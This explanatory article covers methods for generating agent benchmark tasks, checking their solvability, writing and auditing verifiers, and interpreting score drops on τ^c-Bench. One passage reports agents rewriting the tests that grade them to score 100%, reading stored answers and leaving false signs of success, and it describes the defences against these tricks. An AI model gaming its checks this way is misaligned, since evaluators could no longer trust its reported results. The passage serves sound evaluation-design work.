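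At the easier setting, 297 of the 350 candidates (84.9%) remained, compared with 80.0% at the harder one. Noronha and colleagues compared both sets with 300 expert-written tasks and with 217 tasks from Agent World Model, the pipeline that writes tasks before it builds their databases. Human reviewers had kept these 217 out of 300. Both models in the table have since been superseded.

| Task set | Claude Opus 4.6: hard, medium, easy | gpt-oss-120b: hard, medium, easy |
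|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 21.5%, 12.4%, 66.1% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| Agent World Model | 4%, 6%, 90% | 9%, 13%, 78% |
| AutoGym, easier setting | 10%, 34.7%, 55.3% | 33.4%, 40.5%, 26.1% |
| AutoGym, harder setting | 39%, 10%, 51% | 70%, 17%, 13% |

The settings clearly work, and the harder one produced a larger share of hard tasks than the experts did. Noronha and colleagues point out that the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, found many more tasks hard than Claude did, whereas both models should fail broken tasks equally often. This is good evidence that the tasks Claude solved are sound, but only weak evidence about the 39% that Claude found hard. Only 10% were of medium difficulty for Claude, and undetected faults would also produce many hard tasks and few medium ones, because every attempt at a broken task fails.

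Each task cost $2 to $8 in model fees, depending on the model, and took about 16 minutes to generate. Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert-written task costs $500 to $1,000, including quality checks. The $2 to $8 excludes the work of the people who inspected every task the researchers kept, so the saving is smaller than the difference between these figures.

### Keeping the tasks that an agent can solve

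A reference solution tests only one route through the environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that an agent may take a different route and run into faults that the reference solution does not reach. The developers therefore also had a strong model attempt each task, and discarded the tasks it failed on every attempt.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of filter to produce training tasks for agents that type commands. A language model writes a task and private notes on the exact files and results that the tests will check. It then builds the environment, with up to three rounds of corrections, and writes tests that must fail on the starting state. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, then attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. This removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks,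 roughly half of which o3 solved on every attempt.

If the solver has a probability p of completing a sound task on each independent attempt, the chance that the filter keeps the task is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

That is about 15% if p is 1%, 56% if p is 5%, and 97% if p is 20%. Suppose a generator produces 100 sound tasks at each of these three levels. The filter would keep about 15, 56 and 97 of them, and the solver's average success rate would rise from 8.7% on the original 300 tasks to 13.3% on the remaining 168, only because those tasks are easier on average. Keeping 95% of the tasks that the solver completes 1% of the time would take about 300 attempts per task, and no number of attempts would keep a task that the solver can't do at all.

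Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a "capability ceiling". Sullivan and colleagues' check has the same drawback, which matters more in a test than in training. The filter also gives the solver an unfair advantage over other models, because it has already completed every task in the set at least once.

Removing every task that agents fail to solve can discard many valid ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had solved without cheating. For 78, the reference solution worked and there was no sign that technical failures or a verifier open to cheating explained the agents' failures. Another 14 had broken reference solutions, eight suffered mainly from technical failures, four could be passed only by cheating, and 21 had too little evidence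 either way. A filter based on these agents' honest attempts would have discarded all 125. Some of the 78 may still be faulty, since 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

The filter can also keep tasks that it should reject. If both of Ana's books are overdue, an agent that does everything else correctly and picks a book at random will pass half the time. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁶, or more than 99.99%, so the filter would almost certainly keep the task. Such agents would then get only half marks on it, on average. A success can also come from an error in the verifier.

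Hints allow harder tasks to be confirmed as solvable, because the solver only has to complete the task with help. Keren and colleagues use shuffled, incomplete hints in this way. *CLI-Universe* (2026) describes a stricter version for training tasks, which keeps a task only if an agent fails without a hint and succeeds with one. Only 33.6% of candidates passed this and the pipeline's other filters. The rule deliberately removes easy tasks, but a single failure is weak evidence of difficulty, since an agent can easily fail once on a task it normally solves half the time.

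Another option is to use several agents, as in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), so that task selection depends less on one model's strengths. Some pipelines also set an upper limit on success. In *ProgAgent* (2026), an independent agent first writes and runs its own solution to look for inconsistencies between the instruction, the tools and the verifier. DeepSeek V4 Pro then attempts the task eight times at each of four sizes, and the pipeline keeps the task only if between one and six attempts succeed at every size. This removed 35 of 250 tasks. The method is sensible for choosing training tasks, but DeepSeek's score on the rest would partly reflect the cut-offs.

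### Guaranteeing that a solution exists

In some environments, a program can guarantee that a task can be solved without having an agent attempt it. *VERIWORLD* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates 3D tasks, including mazes, for models that work from images. To build a maze, the program starts in one cell, removes the wall between it and an unvisited neighbour, and continues from there, backing up whenever the current cell has no unvisited neighbours. It stops when it has visited every cell. Each new cell connects to one that was already reachable, so there must be a path from the start to the goal.

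For 21 mazes, Zheng and colleagues also provide a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A separate script confirms that the maze generator produces the same grids that the proofs describe. Other tasks have different guarantees. For a box-folding task, the generator unfolds a cube to get the starting layout, so the layout can always be folded up again. Two physics tasks rely on a simulation that always gives the same result for the same action. In one of them, the agent must give the angle and speed of a ball on a curved surface, and the best reported score is only 28%. Guarantees matter when scores are this low, because a flawed task could also produce low scores.

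A game of shooting at a moving target has no such certificate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% on it when it received the details of the scene as data, so at least some versions can be solved. It scored zero when working from images, and that result alone would have left open the possibility that the game was impossible.

None of these checks guarantees that an agent can finish within the permitted number of steps, or that it can observe enough to find a solution. A maze may have a path that the agent can't find because it can't see the walls well enough. In the library example, a generator could start with the final state, in which Ana has *Middlemarch* and *Emma*, then work backwards by putting *Emma* on the shelf and lending Ana *Dracula*. This guarantees that a solution exists, but not that `list_loans` shows which book is overdue.

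Constraint solvers, which search for the best choice under a set of rules, extend this approach to business problems. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) used one to generate 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business program. They wrote the business rules and the goal, such as the lowest cost, as a mathematical problem. For each randomly chosen set of orders, prices and deadlines, the solver looked for an optimal solution. If it found one, the pipeline produced the instruction, starting data, reference solution and verifier from the same set of rules.

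The verifier accepts any final state that obeys the rules and is as good as the solver's solution. If two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent can choose either. Accepting the return of either book is also a way to repair Ana's task when both are overdue. All 300 reference solutions received full marks, and an agent that did nothing scored zero on every task.

The pipeline rejected 732 other samples, 457 of them because the solver ran out of time. Some of those may have been solvable but difficult. An error in the original rules is also hard to detect, because the instruction, the solution and the verifier all contain it and are therefore consistent with each other.

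### Choosing a method, and what people still need to check

A guarantee by construction is the best choice when a short program can express the rules. *AgentOmnia* (2026) recommends solvers mainly for selection, allocation, scheduling and planning. Rana and Ivanov's experts spent about 40 hours on interviews and reviews to produce 29 kinds of task, after which each new task took almost no work. That effort is worthwhile for a large set of tasks, but probably not for a dozen library requests.

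For most office and customer-service tasks, where the answer depends on records and a written policy, it is better to settle the solution first and calculate the answer from the finished data. Attempts by agents are most useful where real software may behave unexpectedly, as on the command line. In a test, though, a task that every agent fails should be reviewed rather than discarded automatically. If the tester can't review these tasks, they should at least report the solver used, the number of attempts and the share of tasks removed.

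Language models can do some of the reviewing. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used one to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of all the tasks and 20.6% of the agent tasks. To check its accuracy, they compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. It had found 14 of the 21 faults, and 58% of its reports matched one of them. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the other reports by hand and found that some were also right. But because the audit missed a third of the known faults and raised false alarms, it can only help people decide which tasks to check first.

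People can also test whether an instruction makes sense to someone who doesn't know the answer. In the review of SWE-Bench Pro, automated audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to complete the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues accepted the rewrite only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 later solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the final set, so at most about four of them can be unsolvable.

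In the library example, the equivalent check is to give a colleague the policy, the five tools and Ana's instruction, but not the reference solution. If the colleague asks which overdue book Ana means, or confidently takes back *Middlemarch*, the task needs to be fixed.

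## Checking whether an agent succeeded

Some of the original τ-bench airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as a ticket change that the rules don't allow. For these tasks, the correct final state is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that did nothing and returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had passed 35%.

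A verifier can accept a wrong attempt, as it did here, or reject a correct one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong attempts it rejects. Even a task that any competent agent can solve will produce misleading scores if either rate is low.

### Four kinds of verifier

A final-state check suits tasks with many valid routes, but it can't show whether the agent followed a required procedure. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that requires a safety check before a critical operation. An agent that skips the safety check can leave the same state as one that performs it. Final-state checks can also reject correct work if their method of reading the state is out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, no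 longer worked because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Tool-sequence matching can confirm that the agent followed a procedure, but it tends to reject harmless differences from the reference solution, such as an extra lookup. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the answer keys for five tasks in BFCL, a set of function-calling tests, conflicted with the rules on leaving out optional arguments. Matching the calls also doesn't check what the agent tells the customer.

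Executable tests run what the agent has produced, usually a program, and check how it behaves. They accept faulty work if it passes the cases tested. KernelBench, in which agents write code for graphics chips, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the input's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Tests can also be too strict. One test in SWE-Bench Pro required "Sample" and rejected "Sample.app".

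A model judge reads the attempt and marks it against a rubric (a list of criteria). It can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly, but its verdicts are less reliable. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge that marks all 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Given identical input twice, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases of the reference answers. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed answers that were 6% off.

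The table gives an example of each error at the library. For executable tests, the task is to repair the faulty `return_book` function.

| Verifier | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The agent lends Ana a third book before it takes one back | Both of Ana's books are overdue, and the agent takes back the one that the target does not name |
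| Tool-sequence matching | The agent makes the right calls, then tells Ana that it couldn't lend her *Emma* | The agent looks up *Emma* before it looks up Ana |
| Executable tests | The repaired function works for *Dracula* but crashes if the book is not on loan | The repaired function works, but words an error message differently from the test |
| Model judge with a rubric | The agent says that it has lent *Emma*, but never made the call | The agent does everything correctly, but reports it in unexpected terms |

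Using several verifiers can reduce these errors. The pipeline in *Agent World Model in the Wild* has agents attempt each task six times. It keeps the task only if a program, a model judge and a second judge that can inspect the environment agree on every attempt. It also tests the judgements with false feedback about the outcome, because language models tend to accept what they are told. However, the verdicts are not independent, because the first judge is given the program's results.

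### A verifier for Ana's task

This pseudocode grades Ana's task by its final state. It computes the target state from the desk's rules instead of running the tools, so a faulty tool can't corrupt the target.

```
function verify_ana(before, after):
    expected = a full copy of before

    delete the loan of B1 to M1 from expected.loans
    add a loan of B3 to M1 to expected.loans
    set the status of B1 in expected.copies to "on shelf"
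    set the status of B3 in expected.copies to "on loan"

    for each table in (members, copies, loans):
        if after[table] differs from expected[table]:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

An agent that does nothing fails, because Ana still has *Dracula* and doesn't have *Emma*. An agent that serves Ana correctly but also returns one of Ben's books fails too, because `expected` still contains Ben's loan. The agent can make the lookups in any order, or repeat them, because they leave all three tables unchanged. If the program gives each new loan a serial number, the comparison should ignore it, since the number may differ between correct attempts.

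One violation still gets through. If the two-book limit appears only in the written policy, an agent can lend *Emma* first and take back *Dracula* afterwards. Ana briefly has three books, but the final state is correct. To catch this, the verifier also needs the log of the agent's calls, and one more test before it returns PASS:

```
    if lend_book(M1, B3) came before return_book(B1) in the log:
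        return FAIL
```

This fixes the order of only the two calls whose order matters.

The verifier needs a different addition when the agent should refuse a request. Suppose Ben has two books, which is his limit, and asks for a third without returning either. The target state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing would pass. The verifier should also require some action, such as sending Ben a message saying that he has reached his limit.

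### Faults in hand-made suites

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten well-known agent benchmarks with a checklist. Seven had faults in how they set up tasks, seven in how they marked them, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail ones. A few other tasks require the agent's reply to contain certain text from the database. An agent that recited the whole database would pass those too and score 40% on the airline tasks.

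WebArena had similar faults on a smaller scale. It accepted replies that contained the right answer among irrelevant text, and its model judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". These faults overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

Other faults let an agent attack the verifier. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, the agent could change the tests that graded its work, so it could score 100% without completing any task. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which an exploit achieved the same result on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because their tests ran in an environment that the agent could alter. Agents can also read stored answers or leave false signs of success. Keeping tests and answers out of the agent's reach, and running the tests in a clean environment after the agent finishes, prevents many of these attacks.

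CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, could count failed attacks as successes. One of its checks looked for a trace in a log that an agent could leave even if its attack failed. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to correct this and another fault, which reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

τ²-bench still has the do-nothing problem. Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers for 146 airline and banking tasks on attempts they knew to be right or wrong. For each task, these included the reference solution, two harmless variations of it, and an attempt that did nothing. They also made near misses by removing one step or slightly changing one value.

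The verifiers judged every attempt correctly on 89 of the tasks. On another 33, they rejected the do-nothing attempt but accepted at least one near miss, and on average they rejected only 53% of the near misses. The remaining 24 were airline tasks where doing nothing passed the database comparison, and for 23 of these the comparison alone determined the score. No verifier rejected a harmless variation, so every error was accepting an attempt that should have failed.

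### When language models write the verifiers

Anyone who generates thousands of tasks will probably want a language model to write the verifiers too. VerifierBench tests how well models do this. For each of 222 tasks, the model receives the instruction and the environment, but not the reference solution, and writes a program that marks any attempt at the task as a pass or a fail. Yin and colleagues then run the program on hidden test cases.

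The 4,993 test cases include 1,566 correct attempts and 3,427 wrong ones. The correct attempts are 222 reference solutions and 1,344 valid variations, which differ in presentation or method. The wrong attempts are 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step, and 798 attacks on the verifier.

In results from the autumn of 2026, the TPRs of 19 models ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and their TNRs from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model was better at rejecting wrong attempts than at accepting correct ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%. Performance depended heavily on the kind of task:

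| Kind of task | Sources | Tasks | Mean TPR | Mean TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | BFCL, ACEBench | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions and final states | τ²-bench, AppWorld, AgentDojo | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | SWE-bench Verified | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The middle row is the most relevant to customer-service and office tasks. In that row, every model's verifiers accepted fewer than half of the correct attempts. A verifier may resist attacks only because it rejects almost everything. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers, for example, accepted none of the attacks in that row, but only 23% of the correct attempts.

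These results come from running all the models in the same agent software. Using other software improved some results and worsened others. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8's TPR rose from 67.7% to 75.8% and its TNR from 86.3% to 90.4%. That was the best result of any combination of model and software, but the model still rejected about a quarter of correct attempts.

#### Verifiers that reject everything

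Most of the wrongly rejected attempts came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. Yin and colleagues had detailed records for nine models, and these verifiers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

Many of the faulty verifiers examined enforced a condition the task didn't contain. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that omitted a lookup of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine correct attempts used that lookup, so the verifier rejected them. A verifier for a retail task identified office items by keywords but omitted "headphones", with the same result.

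The models could test their verifiers before submitting them, but this often didn't help. Of the 16 faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues traced, eight had accepted test attempts that happened to meet the verifier's unnecessary condition. The other eight had never accepted a correct attempt in testing, but the models submitted them anyway. Exploring the environment and testing the verifier counted towards the same limit of 20 runs, and the models sometimes reached it before they had finished testing.

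VerifierBench withholds the reference solution, whereas most task generators have one. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote 75 verifiers that rejected every attempt, which caused 551 of its 587 false rejections. Running the reference solution once would have exposed all 75. On the other 147 tasks, the published averages imply that its verifiers accepted about 97% of correct attempts and rejected about 92% of incorrect ones. Rewriting the 75 faulty verifiers would be better than dropping their tasks, because the test may need tasks of that kind.

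#### The six-check audit

Yin and colleagues also had to make sure that their own test cases and the benchmarks' original verifiers were right. They started with 267 tasks and applied six checks:

1. Replay: run the original verifier on every test case and compare its verdict with the intended one.
2. Repeatability: run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict doesn't change.
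3. Provenance: link each verdict to the exact test case and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. Consistent labels: confirm that no two cases give the verifier identical information but have opposite correct verdicts.
5. Trivial verifiers: confirm that the test cases expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. Mutation testing: deliberately break one check in the original verifier and confirm that the verdict changes on at least one test case.

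The audit removed 45 tasks. It removed all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. It also removed the five BFCL tasks with conflicting answer keys and three SWE-bench tasks in which errors in reading the results could give full credit to an attempt that changed nothing. The remaining 222 tasks passed all six checks, and their test cases detected all 1,410 deliberate faults. This doesn't prove that every verdict is right, because an original verifier and a test case could both be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

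### How marking errors change a score

If an agent completes a share p of its tasks, its score will be

measured rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR).

The first term is the share of attempts that are correct and accepted by the verifier, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and is checked by GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, which have a TPR of 0.674 and a TNR of 0.946. Its measured success rate is 0.60 × 0.674 + 0.40 × 0.054, or about 43%.

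A tester who knows both rates can work backwards:

p = (measured rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The denominator here is 0.62. The verifier also multiplies real differences between agents by this number, so two agents that are really 10 points apart will appear 6.2 points apart. Yin and colleagues rank models by this quantity, multiplied by 100, so their ranking shows how much of a real difference each model's verifiers would preserve.

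The errors can also create a false generalisation gap. Suppose the agent completes 60% of both its familiar and its held-out tasks. If people have corrected every error in the verifiers for the familiar tasks, but the held-out tasks use the generated verifiers above, the agent will score 60% on the familiar tasks and 43% on the held-out ones, a 17-point gap caused entirely by verifier errors.

As long as TPR and TNR add up to more than 1 and are the same for every agent, the errors don't change the expected ranking. But agents have different habits, and a verifier may penalise some of them. The banking verifier that forbade a harmless lookup would fail a careful agent that checks past disputes, and might pass one that never does. Suppose agent A checks more than agent B and completes more tasks, but its extra lookups often cause the verifier to reject correct work:

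| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually completed | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| TPR for this agent's attempts | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| TNR for this agent's attempts | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Measured rate | 0.435 | 0.56 |

Agent B scores much higher than agent A, although agent A is better. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Model judges carry a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that language models favour their own output.

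### Comparing two versions of the rules

Running sample attempts can find only the errors those attempts expose. MANTRA, the generator that Anand and colleagues built, uses Z3, a logic solver, to search for errors in a verifier. A logic solver looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and can often prove that no such values exist.

The pipeline starts with a written manual and a set of tools. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads part of the manual and invents a scenario, such as an employee who wants a monitor that is in stock. It then separately writes two formal versions of the rules. One is a list of checks on which calls the agent must or must not make in the scenario, and in what order. The other is a world model, which states what must be true before each tool can be used and what changes afterwards. A program translates both into logical formulas about sequences of up to 16 calls.

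Z3 then searches for disagreements in two directions. In the forward search, it looks for a sequence of calls that passes every check but uses a tool when the world model forbids it. If it finds one, either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.

The backward search takes each check in turn and looks for a sequence that obeys the world model and passes all the other checks, but fails this one. If W is the world model and C₁ to Cₙ are the checks, the solver tests whether any sequence satisfies

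W ∧ (every Cₖ except Cⱼ) ∧ ¬Cⱼ.

If one does, check j may be stricter than the manual requires.

In the library's world model, `lend_book` would require that the member has fewer than two books. Suppose the checks require only that the agent return *Dracula* and lend *Emma*. The forward search would find a sequence that lends *Emma* first, which passes both checks but breaks the limit, so the checks need a rule about order. Now suppose another check requires the agent to look up Ana before *Emma*. The backward search would find that the world model allows the opposite order, so that check should be removed.

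A language model decides which version is at fault and chooses from a restricted set of edits to repair it. The forward search and repairs run for up to five rounds, and anything still unresolved goes to a person.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 candidate tasks from six manuals, the longest of which had more than 16,000 words. The automatic process approved 297. The researchers inspected all 297 and removed 12 for problems such as checks that required an exact piece of text. They didn't review the candidates that the process left unresolved, so some of those may be sound.

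They found no task where the same mistake appeared in both versions of the rules. That is encouraging, but the same model wrote both versions from the same text, and Z3 can't detect a misreading common to both. Z3 would also miss a conflict that appears only after more than 16 calls. The finished checks cover only tool calls, so they don't test whether the agent gave Ana the right information.

### Better instructions for writing verifiers

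Veritas takes the more direct approach of improving the instructions to the coding agent that writes the verifier. Zhang and colleagues add three things to these instructions. The first is a list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after. If the database can show whether something happened, the database overrides the conversation, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules, mostly from finance and law, for requirements that a task leaves unstated. The third is a set of nine principles, one of which is to use the loosest comparison that still separates correct results from incorrect ones.

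One banking task shows the effect of the first addition. The agent must verify a customer's identity with a call that leaves a record in the database. Zhang and colleagues took a correct attempt and removed that call. An ordinary coding agent's verifier still accepted the attempt because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas verifier rejected it because the record was missing.

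The researchers measured how well verifiers agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts, after checking that those verdicts were sound. Their measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of attempts on which the verdicts agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. They counted a missing verdict as wrong.

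When every system used GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, while the best of seven other coding agents scored 0.73 and 0.39. These leads are modest, since two runs of the same system on τ²-bench differed by as much as 0.08. When both used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding tool did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

Without the principles, Veritas's score on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, well below the 0.56 that the same coding agent scored with none of the three additions. Veritas still had more information than that agent and wrote more checks, but many of those checks rejected correct attempts.

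Even the full system is strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. When the official verifiers erred, they were mostly too lenient. VerifierBench also suggests that generated verifiers are strict, but the two papers share three authors, so their evidence is not fully independent.

### An audit in order

A tester can audit a generated verifier in the following order, starting with the checks that take the least effort. A program can do most of the work in the first five steps.

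1. Run the reference solution three times, resetting the environment each time. Every run must pass.
2. Run one agent that does nothing and another that only claims to have finished. Both must fail.
3. Run correct variations, such as lookups in another order, an extra lookup or a different valid route. All must pass. Successful attempts by several different models are a good source, because they may include routes that the verifier's author didn't think of.
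4. Run near misses that leave out one step, change one value or add an unrelated change, such as returning Ben's book. All must fail.
5. Remove each of the verifier's checks in turn and confirm that at least one wrong attempt now passes. If none does, either the check is redundant or step 4 needs more near misses.
6. Confirm that the agent can't read or change the verifier, its tests or any stored answers.
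7. Have a person mark a random sample of each agent's real attempts without seeing the verdicts, then calculate TPR and TNR separately for each agent. With 60 correct attempts, a TPR of 95% has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the rates clearly differ between agents, repair the verifier and mark every attempt again before ranking them.

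## Separating unfamiliar tasks from harder ones

An agent may score much lower on generated tasks than on old ones even when every task is solvable and every verifier is accurate. The agent may have failed to generalise, or the new tasks may be harder, in which case an agent trained on thousands like them might do just as badly. The tester has to work out how much of the drop comes from each cause.

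### Scores on τ^c-Bench

Keren and colleagues named their generated task set τ^c-Bench. They tested six agents with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer, then retested five of them with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, for a total of 11 agent and simulator pairs. Newer models have since replaced all six agents. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 on the corrected old tasks, then on the new ones.

| Customer | Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
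|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72, 0.34 | 0.88, 0.44 | 0.90, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.36 | 0.35, 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.57, 0.49 | 0.92, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen-32B | 0.50, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.54 | 0.81, 0.72 |
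| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82, 0.56 | 0.87, 0.55 | 0.94, 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.58, 0.34 | 0.69, 0.61 | 0.62, 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen-32B | 0.36, 0.10 | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.28, 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.48, 0.36 | 0.67, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.61 |

Scores fell in 31 of the 33 comparisons. The average over the 11 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.36 at the airline desk, from 0.69 to 0.48 at the retail desk and from 0.60 to 0.47 at the telecom desk. The exceptions were DeepSeek 3.1, which stayed at 0.47 on retail with the Gemini customer, and Qwen-32B, which gained 0.03 (only about three tasks) on telecom with the GPT-5.2 customer.

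Agents were also less consistent on the new tasks. With the GPT-5.2 customer, Gemini 3 Flash's pass^3 fell from 0.68 on the old airline tasks to 0.28 on the new ones. The paper's abstract gives 0.28 as the low end of the model's scores on the new tasks, but compares it with pass@1 scores on the old ones. The model's lowest pass@1 on the new tasks is 0.34.

Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on the old tasks often reflect saturation rather than a robust ability to solve tasks. But the new tasks are novel mainly in how they combine familiar tools, and they are also harder.

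### What makes a task harder

At least five things can lower an agent's score even on a kind of task it knows well:

- **Length.** Every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. On the three desks, Keren and colleagues found that agents scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on long tasks than on short ones.
- **State changes.** A needless lookup does no harm, but a wrong change to the database usually fails the task. Agents scored 16 to 31 points lower on airline and retail tasks with a high proportion of state-changing calls than on those with a low one.
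- **Distractors.** One of the airline distractors is a flight on the right route with no seats left.
- **Vague requests.** The agent has to ask for missing details or find them in the records. Noronha and colleagues' harder setting relied partly on this.
- **Uncooperative users.** *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who behave awkwardly but still supply the information the task needs. Agents' success rates fell substantially.

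The new airline tasks differ from the old ones in all five ways. They are much longer and have nearly three state changes each, up from roughly one.

### How much of the drop comes from hardening

TASTE's hardening stage changes the customer's instructions and adds records, but keeps the reference solution. In one airline task, Liam Cohen wants to change a delayed flight, add bags to another booking and claim compensation. In the plain version he supplies both reservation numbers and asks for the $50 he is due. In the hardened version he tells the agent to find the reservations itself, insists on paying with a card that is not in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150.

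Keren and colleagues ran two agents on both versions of the airline and retail tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer. Success rates were 36% to 55% lower on tasks that Gemini 3 had hardened, and 16% to 37% lower on tasks that GPT-5.2 had hardened. They used Gemini 3 for the final set because it made the tasks harder than GPT-5.2 did.

This is enough to explain much of the headline drop, and perhaps all of it for some agents. With the Gemini customer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72 on the old airline tasks and 0.34 on the new ones. If hardening cut its score by 36%, it would have scored 0.53 on the plain versions, and the new tool combinations and greater length would account for the other half of the drop. If hardening cut its score by 55%, it would have scored 0.76 on the plain versions, higher than on the old tasks.

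### The hardening model and the simulated customer

Gemini models wrote the τ^c-Bench tasks, hardened them and checked that they were solvable. This might help Gemini agents if they easily follow another Gemini model's writing, or hurt them if the traps exploit weaknesses that Gemini models share. The scores show no sign of an advantage. On the airline tasks with the Gemini customer, the two Gemini agents lost 53% and 64% of their scores, while GPT-5.2 lost 14% and Claude lost 11%.

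Evidence from other kinds of test is mixed. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation. When each model also marked the translations, it ranked itself first. When an independent program marked them, the bias was smaller, at 0.09 to 0.24 of a place in a ranking of three. τ^c-Bench also uses a program for marking, so the smaller figure is more relevant. Even that may be too high, because the experiment used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models wrote repetitive text. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can spot anomalies in text. GPT and Gemini models had no advantage on problems written by their own family, and Claude models had a two-point advantage.

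Choosing whichever model makes the tasks hardest also risks changing how the evaluated models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes filtering language-understanding questions against an "adversary" model. Stronger adversaries lowered every model's score, but the ranking depended on which adversary was used. On two of the datasets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the order.

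The simulated customer has a clearer effect. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.49 to 0.34 when Gemini played the customer, but lost by 0.34 to 0.56 when GPT-5.2 played the customer. GPT-5.2's score fell from the old tasks to the new ones by 0.08 with one customer and 0.24 with the other. With 50 tasks, some of this is noise, but a tester with only one simulator could have concluded that either agent copes better, depending on the simulator.

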